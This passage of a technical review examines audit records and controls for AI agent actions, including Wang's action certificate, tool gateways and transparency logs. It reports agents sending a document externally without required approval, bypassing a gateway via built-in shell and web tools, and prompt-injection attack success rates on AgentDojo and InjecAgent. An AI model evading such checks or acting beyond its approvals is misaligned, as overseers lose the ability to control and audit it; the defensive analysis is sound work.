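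Identifiers also get lost. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy an agent's output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip out the data about where it came from. They tested a fallback that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates. In settings with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, which is better than the 0% to 4% of other methods but far too low to establish which agent wrote a given email. They list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of the trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole.

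An identifier that lets an auditor link records across companies also reduces privacy, because those companies can use it to link a user's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier for particular auditors, or using a different one for each service when the services don't need to correlate their records. They acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

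**Missing arguments.** Kühlewind and Birkholz include a sample record of an agent creating a calendar event. It names the agent, the user, the service, the operation and the permission's scope, but not the event's title, time or guests. An equivalent record for the email firm would show that the agent sent an email for alvarez with permission to send email. The records for the lawyer's email and the journalist's would both match their deliveries and appear within the permission.

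The sample is only an illustration, and a final format could include the arguments. But other guidance has the same gap. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, lists the seven items that the draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires in an audit log:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acted for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorization decision
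- the time and a correlation ID
- any attestation or risk information behind the decision
- any later revocation or repair, with its cause

Zhao observes that "the action requested" doesn't have to include a recipient. Logs in common formats may omit the recipient too, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the messages that contain tool arguments optional.

The artifacts have no policy version in common. The authorization server may issue grants under version 3 of P-7, while the guardrail's log has only the number of its own configuration file and the trace has no version. Kasselman and colleagues require firms to version their policies and keep them open to review, but let each firm choose the format. None of the sample records from Kühlewind and Birkholz contains a policy version.

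This matters more when the log contains only a decision, because an auditor who has all the facts (the recipient, the file, the grant and the times) can apply version 3 without relying on anyone else's decision. Suppose the firm had replaced version 3 at midnight on March 15, and its guardrail loaded the new rules some minutes later. The auditor couldn't tell which version produced an "allowed" entry from five past midnight.

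**Approvals recorded by the agent.** If the firm put one identifier on every record of tx-23, the auditor could follow the email from alvarez's request to the click, the tool call and the delivery. The click would still come only from the agent's interface, and by Corollary 2, linking the records cannot turn it into the approval that P-7 requires. The linked records might mislead a hurried auditor more than separate logs would, because they would look like a complete chain of approval.

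The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz can avoid this if a party other than the agent writes the approval record. They want the service that stores the records to be independent, because an agent that records itself can't give an outsider convincing proof. Their sample approval, however, extends an agent's permission from reading a calendar to also writing to it. An auditor could verify that the user approved this change, but not that the user approved a particular event.

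### The remaining gap

Joining the logs would work if firms added the missing fields, kept the identifiers and had someone other than the agent record approvals. Together, the logs would then contain everything that a single record of the action would. The gap lies in what the records contain and who writes them, so a new file format wouldn't close it by itself.

For any one action, the auditor lacks evidence that ties together:

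1. the action, with the arguments that determine its effect
2. the policy and version that applied to it, and the decision under that policy
3. the approval that the policy requires, covering those arguments and given before the action
4. the outcome, and the evidence behind the decision

At least the approval has to come from a writer that the agent and its harness don't control. An auditor also couldn't rely on the links between the four items if the agent or its harness could alter them.

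Wang similarly describes the missing object as one record of what action was admitted, under whose authority, with what approval and on what evidence. Zhao's results add the condition about the record's writer. Munoz, whose company publishes its own format for such a record, locates the gap at authorization. When an agent proves its identity and presents a permission, these steps leave short-lived credentials, but the decision to allow the action leaves no lasting signed record. The email firm's authorization server does keep a log, but for tx-31 that log was the only independent record of an approval, and the firm lost it.

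Each record that closed this gap would cover only one action. Such a record would settle whether tx-23 complied, and a copy kept elsewhere would have preserved the answer for tx-31. To audit all of March, the auditor would still have to compare the records with the gateway's deliveries.

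## The action certificate: one proposed per-action record

In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang proposes keeping the decision, approval, outcome and evidence for a single action in one record, called an action certificate. Wang argues that an auditor who wants to know whether one action was allowed must otherwise piece together the answer from system cards, traces, guardrails and attestations, because each covers a different question.

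Wang also wants the record to stay usable when the software changes. Publishing a document might appear as a shell command in a coding tool, a tool call in an agent framework, or a change of state on a hosted platform. Wang calls each of these systems a runtime. A firm that used all three would have three kinds of log for the same act, and a rule written for one might not work on the others.

The design is part of OSuite, a commercial product that connects to a firm's agents and manages their approvals and records. Product Hunt's page *OSuite* calls the product a "governance control plane for AI agent fleets".

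### Five parts

For an action a, Wang defines the certificate as:

C(a) = (E(a), Qᵣ(a), Qₕ(a), P(a), I(a))

| Part | Name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| E(a) | Action envelope | The proposed action and its goal, the agent, the runtime, the permissions, the workflow and the destination |
| Qᵣ(a) | Runtime receipts | What the surrounding software observed or enforced before the input, before the tool call, after it, and before the output |
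| Qₕ(a) | Approval receipts | Who decided, what they decided, when, in which workflow, and where the decision came from |
| P(a) | Proof state | A summary, the evidence and the results of checks, kept so that someone can replay the decision |
| I(a) | Integrity references | Hashes, attestations or other material that helps to reveal later changes |

The envelope also identifies the person who requested the action, the policy owner, the runtime owner and the final authority. An ordinary trace rarely includes all four.

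### One publication, five checkpoints

Suppose the email firm connects its agent to OSuite, and in April alvarez asks the agent to send a press release to a newspaper. The agent's software calls OSuite at five checkpoints:

1. **Admissibility** (`guard`). The software describes the proposed email before sending it. OSuite can allow it, allow it with a warning, ask for a simulation first, require approval or block it. Here it requires approval.
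2. **Opening** (`createAction`). OSuite creates the record to which all later entries attach.
3. **Assumptions** (`recordAssumption`). The software records what the agent relied on, for example that the embargo on the press release has ended. If that turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can see that the decision rested on it.
4. **Approval** (`waitForApproval`). The action waits while a person decides.
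5. **Outcome** (`updateOutcome`). The software reports the result, and OSuite closes the record.

The finished certificate might look like this. The values are invented, and the two fields marked "added" are not on Wang's list.

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Action and goal | Send an email, to give the newspaper the press release |
| | Agent and requester | doc-agent 2.4.1, alvarez |
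| | Runtime and connection | Framework SDK, with the OSuite calls built into the code |
| | Recipient (added) | The newspaper's news desk |
| | Attachment hash (added) | 41be… |
| | Destination | Outside mail host, public, owned by the newspaper |
| | Account | Company account |
| | External write, sensitive content, reversible | Yes, no, no |
| | Approval enforceability | `pre_execution_gate` |
| | Assumption | The embargo has ended |
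| | Policy owner, final authority | Head of IT, OSuite certificate |
| Runtime receipts | Stages received | Three of four, with the one before the output missing |
| Approval receipts | Decision | alvarez approved at 11:20:41, under grant g-6102 |
| Proof state | Policy and route | P-7 version 3, approval required |
| | Outcome | Mail gateway accepted the email at 11:20:44 |
| | Kind of proof | `execution_proof` |
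| Integrity | Hash of the bundle | c07a… |

An auditor couldn't check this email against P-7 without the added fields. Wang's fields include the destination's type and host, which would identify the newspaper's mail server but not the recipient, and they don't include a hash of the file. Wang presents the list as a minimum, so the firm could add the recipient and the hash, but it would have to know to ask for them.

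### Where an action goes and whether it can be undone

The destination, account and reversibility fields belong to what Wang calls the externality context, which has ten fields. Four describe the destination: its type, who can see it, who owns it, and which organization's area of a shared service it belongs to. Two cover the account and the client program. Three record whether the action writes to an outside system, whether it involves sensitive content, and whether anyone can reverse it. The tenth records the enforceability of the approval.

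OSuite decides on the action and this context together, because the same command can be harmless or serious depending on where it sends data. An upload to the firm's own storage may need no approval, while the same upload to a public folder in an employee's personal account could be a leak. A log with only the employee's name and the word "upload" would look the same in both cases. Wang argues that knowing who acted isn't enough when the risk comes from the account, the program or the destination.

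For the March 6 press email, the context would have shown that the recipient was external and that the email could not be recalled once sent. Both are good reasons to require a person's approval, even if the text is harmless.

### Could the approval have stopped the action?

An approval recorded after an email has left can't have prevented anything, yet in many logs it looks the same as one that came first. The certificate therefore puts each action in one of four classes:

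| Class | What happened | What an auditor can conclude from "approved" |
|---|---|---|
| `pre_execution_gate` | OSuite, or a control attached to it, could pause the action before it took effect | The action could have waited for the decision |
| `delegated_runtime_control` | Another control near the agent enforced the decision, and OSuite kept the record | It depends on the evidence from that other control |
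| `runtime_controlled` | The action ran under the runtime's own control, with no firm stop for review | The approval may not have been able to stop it |
| `observe_only` | OSuite imported the evidence after the action, or after the agent gave up | OSuite can't claim to have prevented anything |

This is one of the best ideas in the design, because a vendor has an obvious incentive to present all four as "human approved". But the class is only a label, and an auditor should test it. DashClaw, a separate open-source toolkit whose calls have some of the same names, illustrates the problem. According to the copy of its documentation on Socket, a site that lists software packages, DashClaw's server responds that an action is pending, and the agent is then responsible for pausing until a person decides. If nothing else blocks the action, an agent with a bug could ignore the response and carry on.

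To check the class for the email agent, the auditor could ask the firm to submit a harmless test email, refuse the approval, and look in the mail gateway's log for a delivery. If the email went out anyway, `pre_execution_gate` was the wrong label.

### Records of actions that didn't happen

A blocked action often leaves little evidence because there is no result to log, but Wang's design still closes a record for it. The proof state shows whether an action ran, is still pending, has only partial proof of execution, or did not run. The last state, `non_execution_proof`, covers emails that a rule blocked and tasks that the agent abandoned.

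If the certificate had been in use on March 6 with a rule that enforced P-7, the click in the chat window would not have satisfied the rule, and the press email would not have gone out. The record would include the attempt, the recipient, the policy and the fact that approval was missing. If the agent had then rewritten the email and tried again, an auditor would have records of both attempts.

The `non_execution_proof` record is good evidence that OSuite refused this request, but despite its name, it doesn't prove that the document never reached the journalist. The auditor would still need the gateway's log for that, because the agent might have sent the document by a route that OSuite doesn't cover.

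### What "proof" means here

Wang takes the phrase "proof-carrying" from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In this scheme, a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a safety rule, and the computer that receives it checks the proof before running it. The receiver doesn't have to trust the program's author, because a false proof would fail the check.

Some recent proposals apply this to agents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the agent must supply a proof with each call, and a checker called the Airlock verifies it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof that an action satisfies a formal specification. These proofs still depend on someone having written the right specification and described the tools accurately.

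Wang's certificate contains no proof of this kind. Its proof is a bundle of a readable summary, the evidence, the results of checks, and a manifest, which includes a hash computed from the other contents in a standard order. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, uses "proof" for a signed record and acknowledges that such a proof can be trusted only as far as its signer. The same is true of an action certificate.

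An auditor can replay the bundle, which means recomputing the decision from the stored facts and comparing it with the original. The model doesn't run again and no second email goes out. OSuite recomputes the envelope, the risk result, the policy snapshot and the contents of the manifest, then looks for four problems:

| Problem | Example at the email firm |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Someone deleted the approval receipt |
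| Manifest mismatch | Someone changed the recipient after the record closed |
| Policy drift | The stored decision used version 3 of P-7, and the replay uses version 4 |
| Risk drift | The same facts now produce a materially different risk result |

Replay is more useful than reading an old log, because it can reveal that a decision no longer follows from the facts and rules on file. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for its own receipts. But a replay needs the full history. *AID-Guard* (2026), another authorization design, requires that all the public and protected records be available, that their signatures and links be valid, and that the bundle match a reference held by the authority that issued the permission. If required evidence is missing, AID-Guard returns "incomplete", which would usually make the action undecidable for an auditor.

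A replay can also succeed when the original decision relied on false information. Suppose the agent's software wrongly labels the news desk's address as internal. OSuite allows the email without approval and stores the false label. A replay months later uses the same label, so it produces the same decision and a matching manifest. The record is consistent and unchanged, but the firm still sent a document to a journalist without approval.

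Genuine evidence can also fail to support a claim. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that link an agent's claims to passages in its tool records, and notes that a receipt can be valid in form while the passage it cites is insufficient. A person, or some other check of meaning, still has to determine whether the passage supports the claim.

### The test

Wang tested the design on 24 seed cases, replaying each in four runtime families to get 96 traces. The families were agent frameworks, gateways, managed platforms, and systems that OSuite can only observe or import records from. The cases ranged from reading internal data to sending data outside the firm and attempting forbidden destructive actions. The benchmark labeled 24 traces "allow", 20 "simulate first", 28 "require approval" and 24 "block".

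The comparison was with a set of fixed rules and with a heuristic that reduces each action to a single score:

| Method | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Share of severe cases caught | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 56 of 96 | 0.583 | 100% | 40.0% |
| Single score | 36 of 96 | 0.375 | 77.8% | 18.2% |
| Action certificate | 96 of 96 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |

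The static rules missed no severe case, but 60% of their blocks were wrong, so a firm using them would also stop a lot of legitimate work. The single score did badly on missed severe cases and on wrong blocks.

All 96 certificates were ready for replay, and their manifests stayed stable. OSuite's decisions took 0.35 milliseconds on average and at most 0.72 milliseconds in 99% of cases. This delay is negligible for an email agent, which may wait minutes for human approval.

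The runtime receipts were much less complete. Wang measures completeness as:

receipt completeness = expected stages with a receipt ÷ expected stages

The press release, with three receipts out of four, would score 0.75. The test as a whole scored 0.516, so roughly half of the expected evidence from the runtimes was missing. Wang attributes this to deliberately including runtimes that OSuite can only observe. Passing the "ready for replay" check guarantees little, since every one of these records passed it.

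An auditor who sees a completeness score should ask who decided which stages to expect. A firm that expected only one receipt from its agent, and received it, would score 1.000. The formula also gives 1.000 when no stages are expected but some receipts are received.

### Taking parts away

Wang then removed one component at a time, which researchers call ablation. Converting the published rates into counts makes the results easier to interpret:

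| Version | Wrong decisions | Sent for approval | Manifest stability | Records with complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 96 | 28 | 1.000 | 96 |
| Without the externality context | 12 of 96 | 16 | 1.000 | 96 |
| Without enforceability | 8 of 96 | 36 | 1.000 | 96 |
| Without the integrity part | 0 of 96 | 28 | 0.000 | 68 |

Without the externality context, the system made 12 mistakes and sent 12 fewer cases for approval. All 12 mistakes must therefore have been cases that needed a person's approval but weren't sent for it. These errors would matter most to the email firm. The published figures don't show how many of the 12 cases the system allowed and how many it blocked or simulated.

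Removing enforceability instead sent eight extra cases for approval. These match the version's eight mistakes, so it wasted reviewers' time but did not skip any approval that the benchmark required.

Removing the integrity part left every decision unchanged but reduced manifest stability to zero. The drop follows almost by definition, because the integrity part supplies what makes a manifest stable. The result confirms that the software is divided as Wang describes. A test that altered finished records and counted how many changes the system detected would have been more informative.

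The ablations also leave most of the system's advantage unexplained. The full system got 40 more cases right than the static rules. It still got 28 more right without the externality context, and 32 more without enforceability. Much of the advantage could come from OSuite's decision rules and thresholds, which Wang doesn't publish.

### How much weight the test can bear

Wang works for Ond Holdings, the company behind OSuite, and the company controls the cases, the labels and the thresholds. To avoid helping others copy the product, Wang withholds the list of cases, the exact thresholds, the weights of the single-score heuristic and the rules for particular connections. That is a reasonable commercial choice, but outsiders can't check whether a label was sensible or whether the competing methods were tested fairly.

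A perfect score is therefore weak evidence, because if the same people write the rules and label the cases, 96 out of 96 may show only that they were consistent. Wang accepts part of this, describing the result as close agreement between the system and the categories the benchmark was built to test, and warns against expecting the same performance in use. *Matoi* (2026), a later paper that builds on the OSuite design, makes the general point that matching a local answer key is not evidence of generalization.

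The 96 cases may also amount to only 24 independent ones. All four label counts are multiples of four, and so are the numbers of correct decisions for every method, as would happen if each seed case came out the same way in all four runtimes. The published totals can't confirm this. If the cases were a random sample of real work, an auditor who saw no errors in 96 independent cases could rule out an error rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but with 24 cases the limit would be about 12%.

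The review rate adds no information beyond the accuracy figure. OSuite sent 28 of the 96 traces (29.2%) for approval, exactly the number the benchmark had labeled for approval, and any method with a perfect score would have the same rate. Wang's stated goal is to miss as few severe actions as possible within a limited budget for human review, but the test didn't vary the budget. A firm also can't use the figure to plan its staffing, because the rate depends on what its agent does. At 29.2%, an agent that took 1,000 actions a month would need 292 approvals, but one that mostly read internal files might need only a handful.

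The score also measures whether OSuite's decisions were correct, not whether it prevented the actions. In one of the four runtime families, OSuite could only observe the systems or import their records. If a trace from that family was labeled "block", OSuite could return the correct decision after the action had already happened.

### What an independent test would need

Someone outside the company would have to write the cases and label them from a published policy before seeing how OSuite handles them. Two people could label each case separately, since disagreements would show where the policy is unclear. The company would then freeze its rules and thresholds, and the tester would run the cases and publish every decision so others could recount the results by seed case and by runtime. If some cases had to stay secret to prevent vendors from tuning their products to them, an independent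 body could hold those cases.

The competing methods should be given the same information as OSuite. A good baseline would be an ordinary policy engine that receives the destination, the account and the grant, with rules written by someone trying to make it perform as well as possible. If it also scored close to 100%, the case for the certificate would depend on its records rather than its decisions.

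For an auditor, the records are more important to test. The tester could plant known faults in otherwise good certificates, such as a false destination, a missing approval, an approval for a different file, or an email sent without calling `guard`. Auditors unaware of the faults would then return verdicts from the certificates alone, from the firm's ordinary joined logs alone, and from both together. The certificate would be worth producing if it helped them reach correct verdicts more often or faster, without accepting more false records as true.

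Finally, the test should use working agents and a mail system that can deliver messages to test accounts, because otherwise the tester could not find out whether a refused approval stops an email.

### How much of the gap it fills

If every entry in a certificate is true, it supplies most of the evidence that the four artifacts leave out:

| Missing evidence | What a true certificate supplies | What may still be missing |
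|---|---|---|
| The action and the arguments that determine its effect | The action, goal, destination and account | The exact recipient and the file's hash, unless the firm adds them |
| The policy, its version and the decision | The route and a snapshot of the policy | Proof that the policy snapshot was the one in force |
| An earlier approval for those arguments | The person, the decision, the time and the enforceability class | A link between the approval and this exact file and recipient |
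| The outcome and the evidence behind the decision | The result, the assumptions and the replay bundle | Receipts that the runtime never produced |

The link between approval and action matters most for P-7, and Wang returned to it a month later. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) describes approval drift, in which a person approves one description and the agent does something else. It proposes translating each action into a standard form, hashing that form, and attaching the approval to the hash. A command to publish code would then have the same hash whether the agent ran it directly or wrapped it inside another command, and the approval would no longer apply if the target changed.

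Whether this protects an email depends on which details go into the hash. Wang's listed fields include the tool, the operation, the systems touched and the target, but no hash of the content. If the firm used only those fields, two emails to the same newspaper with different attachments could have the same hash, and approval of the press release might also cover a confidential document. To prevent this, the firm would need to include the attachment's hash. *Matoi* reports that OSuite has since added tighter constraints on operations, resources and destinations, and evidence for each occurrence of an action, so the current product may handle this better than the published certificate.

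An auditor also has to trust the translation. Wang publishes the format and the hash-checking code, but the production parsers remain part of the paid product. An outsider can therefore confirm that a hash matches the translated action, but can't fully check that the translation matches what the agent did. *CAVA* lists dependence on one vendor's parser among the threats it is meant to address.

The agent's own software supplies many of the certificate's facts, including the description of the email, the assumptions and the outcome. A false description can pass every later check, and an email sent without a call to `guard` has no certificate. The certificate for the press release would be strong evidence that this email met P-7 if the mail gateway and the authorization server had matching entries, but without them it would only be the firm and its vendor's own account.

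OSuite can keep an approval outside the agent's control, which is better than a click in the chat window. Wang also insists that the OSuite certificate remain the final authority when other systems contribute receipts. That gives the firm one place to look, but an auditor who doubts the firm or Ond Holdings needs a copy that neither can rewrite. Wang makes outside signatures and ledgers optional, so a certificate can be complete by OSuite's standard without them.

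## Choosing who writes and signs the record

A certificate that only the firm and its vendor can vouch for won't convince an auditor who doubts them both. The firm therefore has to choose which system writes the record of each action and who holds the signing key. The email firm has five candidates:

| Where the record is made | What it can record | How an action can escape it | Whom the auditor has to trust |
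|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | Model calls, tool calls and local actions such as file edits | The harness omits or falsifies an entry | The team that runs the agent |
| A tool gateway, which decides on each tool call | The call, its arguments and the decision | The agent uses a built-in tool or a script instead | Whoever runs the gateway and holds its keys |
| The authorization server | Who approved what, and when | The agent uses a password or key it already has | The firm's identity team |
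| A separate signing device | Each request that needs the agent's key, including refused ones | The action needs no key | The hardware's maker and the machine's administrator |
| The receiving service | What arrived, and when | The agent uses a different service | The company or team that runs the service |

Recording in the harness is the easiest option, and good engineering can make the result much better than an ordinary trace. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that packs a whole run into one file, signs it, obtains a timestamp and adds the file to an append-only log. In ten test scenarios, the recorder captured every expected model call and every expected call over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its completeness was only 0.652 when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced,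 because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

### Tool gateways

A tool gateway can block an action until the evidence is stored. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks six conditions before each call. The agent must have a verified identity and sufficient permission. The call must belong to the current task and policy version, fit the task the user declared, and have any required approval. The evidence store must also be working, and if it is unreachable, the gateway blocks the call.

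For high-impact actions, each approval works only once and is tied to a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. When Muruaga tried to reuse an approval with different parameters, the gateway rejected it. As long as the parameters included the recipient and the file, an approval for the lawyer's document would not have released the email to the press.

Because the gateway stores the evidence before passing the email on, the entry shows only that the gateway allowed the email. The mail service might then have rejected it, so the firm also needs a record of the result.

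Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, after the agent's first legitimate call, so that the test of the gateway would not depend on how well a model resists manipulation. This test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, starts from a prepared history in which the agent has already read the malicious text.

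| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros come mainly from rules against combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message in the same session. These results depend on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. The 60.4% consists of single actions that the agent had permission to take but whose parameters made them harmful. An email to the wrong person is one such action, so the firm would have to rely on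 the approval check to stop it. The tests confirm that the gateway refuses calls when the store is down, but otherwise they measure blocking and provide little evidence about the log.

A gateway on the agent's own machine is only as safe as that machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the rules, keys and log on a separate host that the agent has no credentials for. The user signs every message, and each tool call must name the latest signed message. Reading "the owner has approved this" in a document gives the agent no extra authority.

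Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios on 15 models. Among the 14 that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call the models attempted. Kodathala points out that the blocking follows directly from the policy, which forbids the user to call those tools. In a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

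The most important finding for an auditor is that, in trials with two agent runtimes, the model used the built-in shell, file and web tools for the sensitive action when they stayed on, and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have passed every integrity check but omitted that action. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A program can check the configuration for overlapping tools, the firm can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or the gateway can keep all the passwords and keys, so a call that bypasses it can't log in anywhere.

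The signatures in this design also have limited value to outsiders. The user and the gateway share one secret key, so the gateway could produce a valid signature for a message that alvarez never sent. Signing with a shared key is fast, and it is adequate for a firm that trusts its own gateway. An auditor who doesn't trust the firm needs users to sign with private keys that the gateway doesn't hold. The system also issues receipts as QR codes, which cover the user, the message and a hash of the message's text. Kodathala describes these receipts as proof that a person authorized a specific action. A receipt would show that alvarez asked for a summary to go out, but not that alvarez approved a named recipient and file, as P-7 requires.

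### One decision, several enforcement points

An email may pass an identity check, a data filter and a network filter, each with its own log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes deciding once what happens to the email, in a component called the reasoning plane. The network, identity, endpoint and data planes carry out the decision, and each adds an entry to a shared record showing whether it did so. The record also contains the policy clauses applied and the full chain of people and agents behind the request. If the decision was to block the email and the network plane never added its entry, an auditor can see from the shared record that the entry is missing.

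The published tests used simulated planes, so they can't show whether a real network filter would report accurately. The software computed permissions correctly for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, and 99% of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. In each of 2,000 other trials, the tester deleted one random record from a log. A plain hash chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a separately attested copy of the latest hash raised this to 100%.

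The misses were all deletions at the end of the log. The miss rate probably reflects the length of the test logs, since logs of eight or nine records would produce about that rate. In a log of 10,000 records, a random deletion would almost never hit the last record, but someone hiding an email they had just sent would delete that one.

The reasoning plane both decides and signs, which makes it an attractive target. The paper calls a compromise of this plane catastrophic and recommends anchoring the integrity of the records outside it.

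### Authorization servers and signing devices

The authorization server keeps the best record of approvals, but it can't record what the agent does with a permission afterward. It also has nothing to record when the agent uses a key already stored on its machine. Such keys are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the usual protocol for issuing grants.

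Ganesan proposes taking such keys away from the agent. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps them in secure hardware and signs a request only if it falls within a mandate. The mandate, which a person signs in advance, lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry date. For riskier actions, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone and asks for a signature that covers only that action. The authenticator records each request it signs or refuses, and signs the record with a key that the agent can't reach.

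Each signed request includes the latest hash from the authenticator's log, so every service the agent contacts receives a checkpoint. If the mail provider keeps its copies of these hashes, the firm can't rewrite the log without contradicting them. File edits and other local actions need no key, so the authenticator can't observe them. If the harness reports them, the log labels those entries as reported by the runtime, so an auditor can give them less weight without working out where each one came from.

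Ganesan hasn't built the full system and reports no measurements. Ganesan judges that the system would have blocked three of five documented incidents and contained the other two, which is plausible but untested. On most desktop computers, the operating system can't prove which program asked for a signature, and an administrator can defeat the authenticator's own check.

### The receiving service

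The mail gateway records the emails that reach it, whatever the agent's software reports. If another company runs the gateway, the audited firm can't edit the gateway's log. The gateway can't record an email that a guardrail stopped before it arrived, and it usually has no record of who approved the emails that did arrive.

A service often can't distinguish an agent from a person, because both log in with the same credentials. Ganesan identifies this as one of four weaknesses that recur across the incidents. For the same reason, the auditor in Zhao's case couldn't establish who sent the fourth email from the shared account. If the agent had its own key, the service could log which key signed each request, and the auditor could attribute that email to the agent or rule the agent out.

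### Checking claims of completeness

Several of these designs promise a complete record. An auditor should restate each promise with the paths it covers:

| Design | Statement about completeness | Paths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Agents | No executed action lacks evidence | Calls through the tool gateway |
| Five-plane architecture | Complete by construction | Decisions that the agent's software submits to the reasoning plane |
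| Agent Authenticator | Observes every action that touches a service | Requests that need a key it holds |
| aiAuthZ | Every decision joins the log | Calls routed through the gateway |
| NovaFabric | 0.652 in ten scenarios | The kinds of event it captures so far |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Completeness is not a goal | Events that reach the recorder |

The claim for Agent Authenticator is too broad as worded, because an agent could upload a document to a public website that requires no login, and the authenticator would never receive a request to sign. The five-plane design could in principle intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the record. At present, the tool call is the only one of these points that every runtime exposes.

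Bindschaedler and colleagues make the weakest claim for their recorder, and the claim is accurate. The firm could rule out a bypass for P-7 by showing that the agent's machine can reach the mail service only through the tool gateway. The auditor could check this against the deliveries.

### Timestamps, transparency logs and blockchains

Whichever system writes the record, an outsider should regularly receive a checkpoint, the latest hash of the log. A timestamp authority signs the hash together with the current time. A transparency log adds it to a public or shared list that nobody can edit without detection. The IETF published a standard architecture for such logs, SCITT (RFC 9943), in 2026. A SCITT service registers signed statements and returns receipts that let anyone holding one detect a later deletion or a second, conflicting version. A firm can also publish the hash on a blockchain,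 a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options:

| Method | What the parties have to trust | Who can check | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key | Negligible |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Anyone with a proof from the log | Low |
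| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Anyone with the record and a proof | Medium |

The main advantage of a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for a firm and an auditor who already know each other.

The fee estimates come from 100 transactions on a test network. Publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events (0.23 cents per hash) on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 (about $6.89 per hash) on Ethereum itself. If the email firm published a separate hash for each of 200 emails, it would pay about 46 cents on the low-cost network or $1,377 on Ethereum. These figures are rough because fees fluctuate.

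Publishing hashes less often saves money but gives an intruder more time to rewrite recent entries. At one event per second, publishing a hash every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries that an intruder could still change. An operator can also delay publication on purpose, so someone outside the firm has to notice when an expected hash doesn't appear. The blockchain holds only the hash, so if the firm loses the log, the auditor can prove that it existed but can't read it.

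*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that a published hash proves a record existed in that exact form by the time of publication and hasn't changed since. Like other seals, the hash doesn't show that the record is true or complete. It may not show the order of events either, since the order of entries on a blockchain can depend on fees, batching and network delays.

P-7 requires approval before sending, so the order of the two events matters. In Zhao's example, alvarez approved the March 4 email three seconds before the agent sent it. If the firm had published one hash covering both events a minute later, an outsider would know only that both records existed by then. The firm could have written the approval after the email was sent. To prove the order from outside evidence, the firm would have to get the approval timestamped before releasing the email.

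### What the internet drafts specify

A common format would make records from different systems easier to compare. The IETF has several Internet-Drafts on the subject. These are working documents that can change or expire, and none of the three below is a standard.

| Draft | What a record contains | What P-7 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A format for agent audit logs, which Bindschaedler and colleagues describe | JSON entries linked by hashes, with optional signatures | Mandatory signatures and an outside checkpoint |
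| The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz | In its samples, the agent, user, service, operation and scope, with IDs that link events | The recipient, the file's hash and the policy version |
| AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues | Seven items, including the agent, the user, the action requested and the decision | The recipient and the file's hash, as explicit fields |

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the first draft has no way to disclose only selected entries, and it came with no tests. AIMS is further along than the other two because an IETF working group on workload identity (WIMSE) has taken it up, but Ganesan still listed it as work in progress in November 2026. The seven items that Munoz lists may change in a later version, so a contract that refers to any of these drafts should give the draft's version number. AIMS doesn't specify whether "the action requested" includes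 the recipient and the attachment's hash, so a firm that adopts it should define the phrase to include both.

### Cost and delay

Operators may object that recording will slow their agents down. Muruaga reports that 99% of decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop-class processor, but this excludes the network and the time to write to the evidence store. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a central store with 314 machines in ten regions. It lost no records, but it never handled more than 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. If an agent had to wait for such a store before every action, some of its emails would be delayed by almost half a minute.

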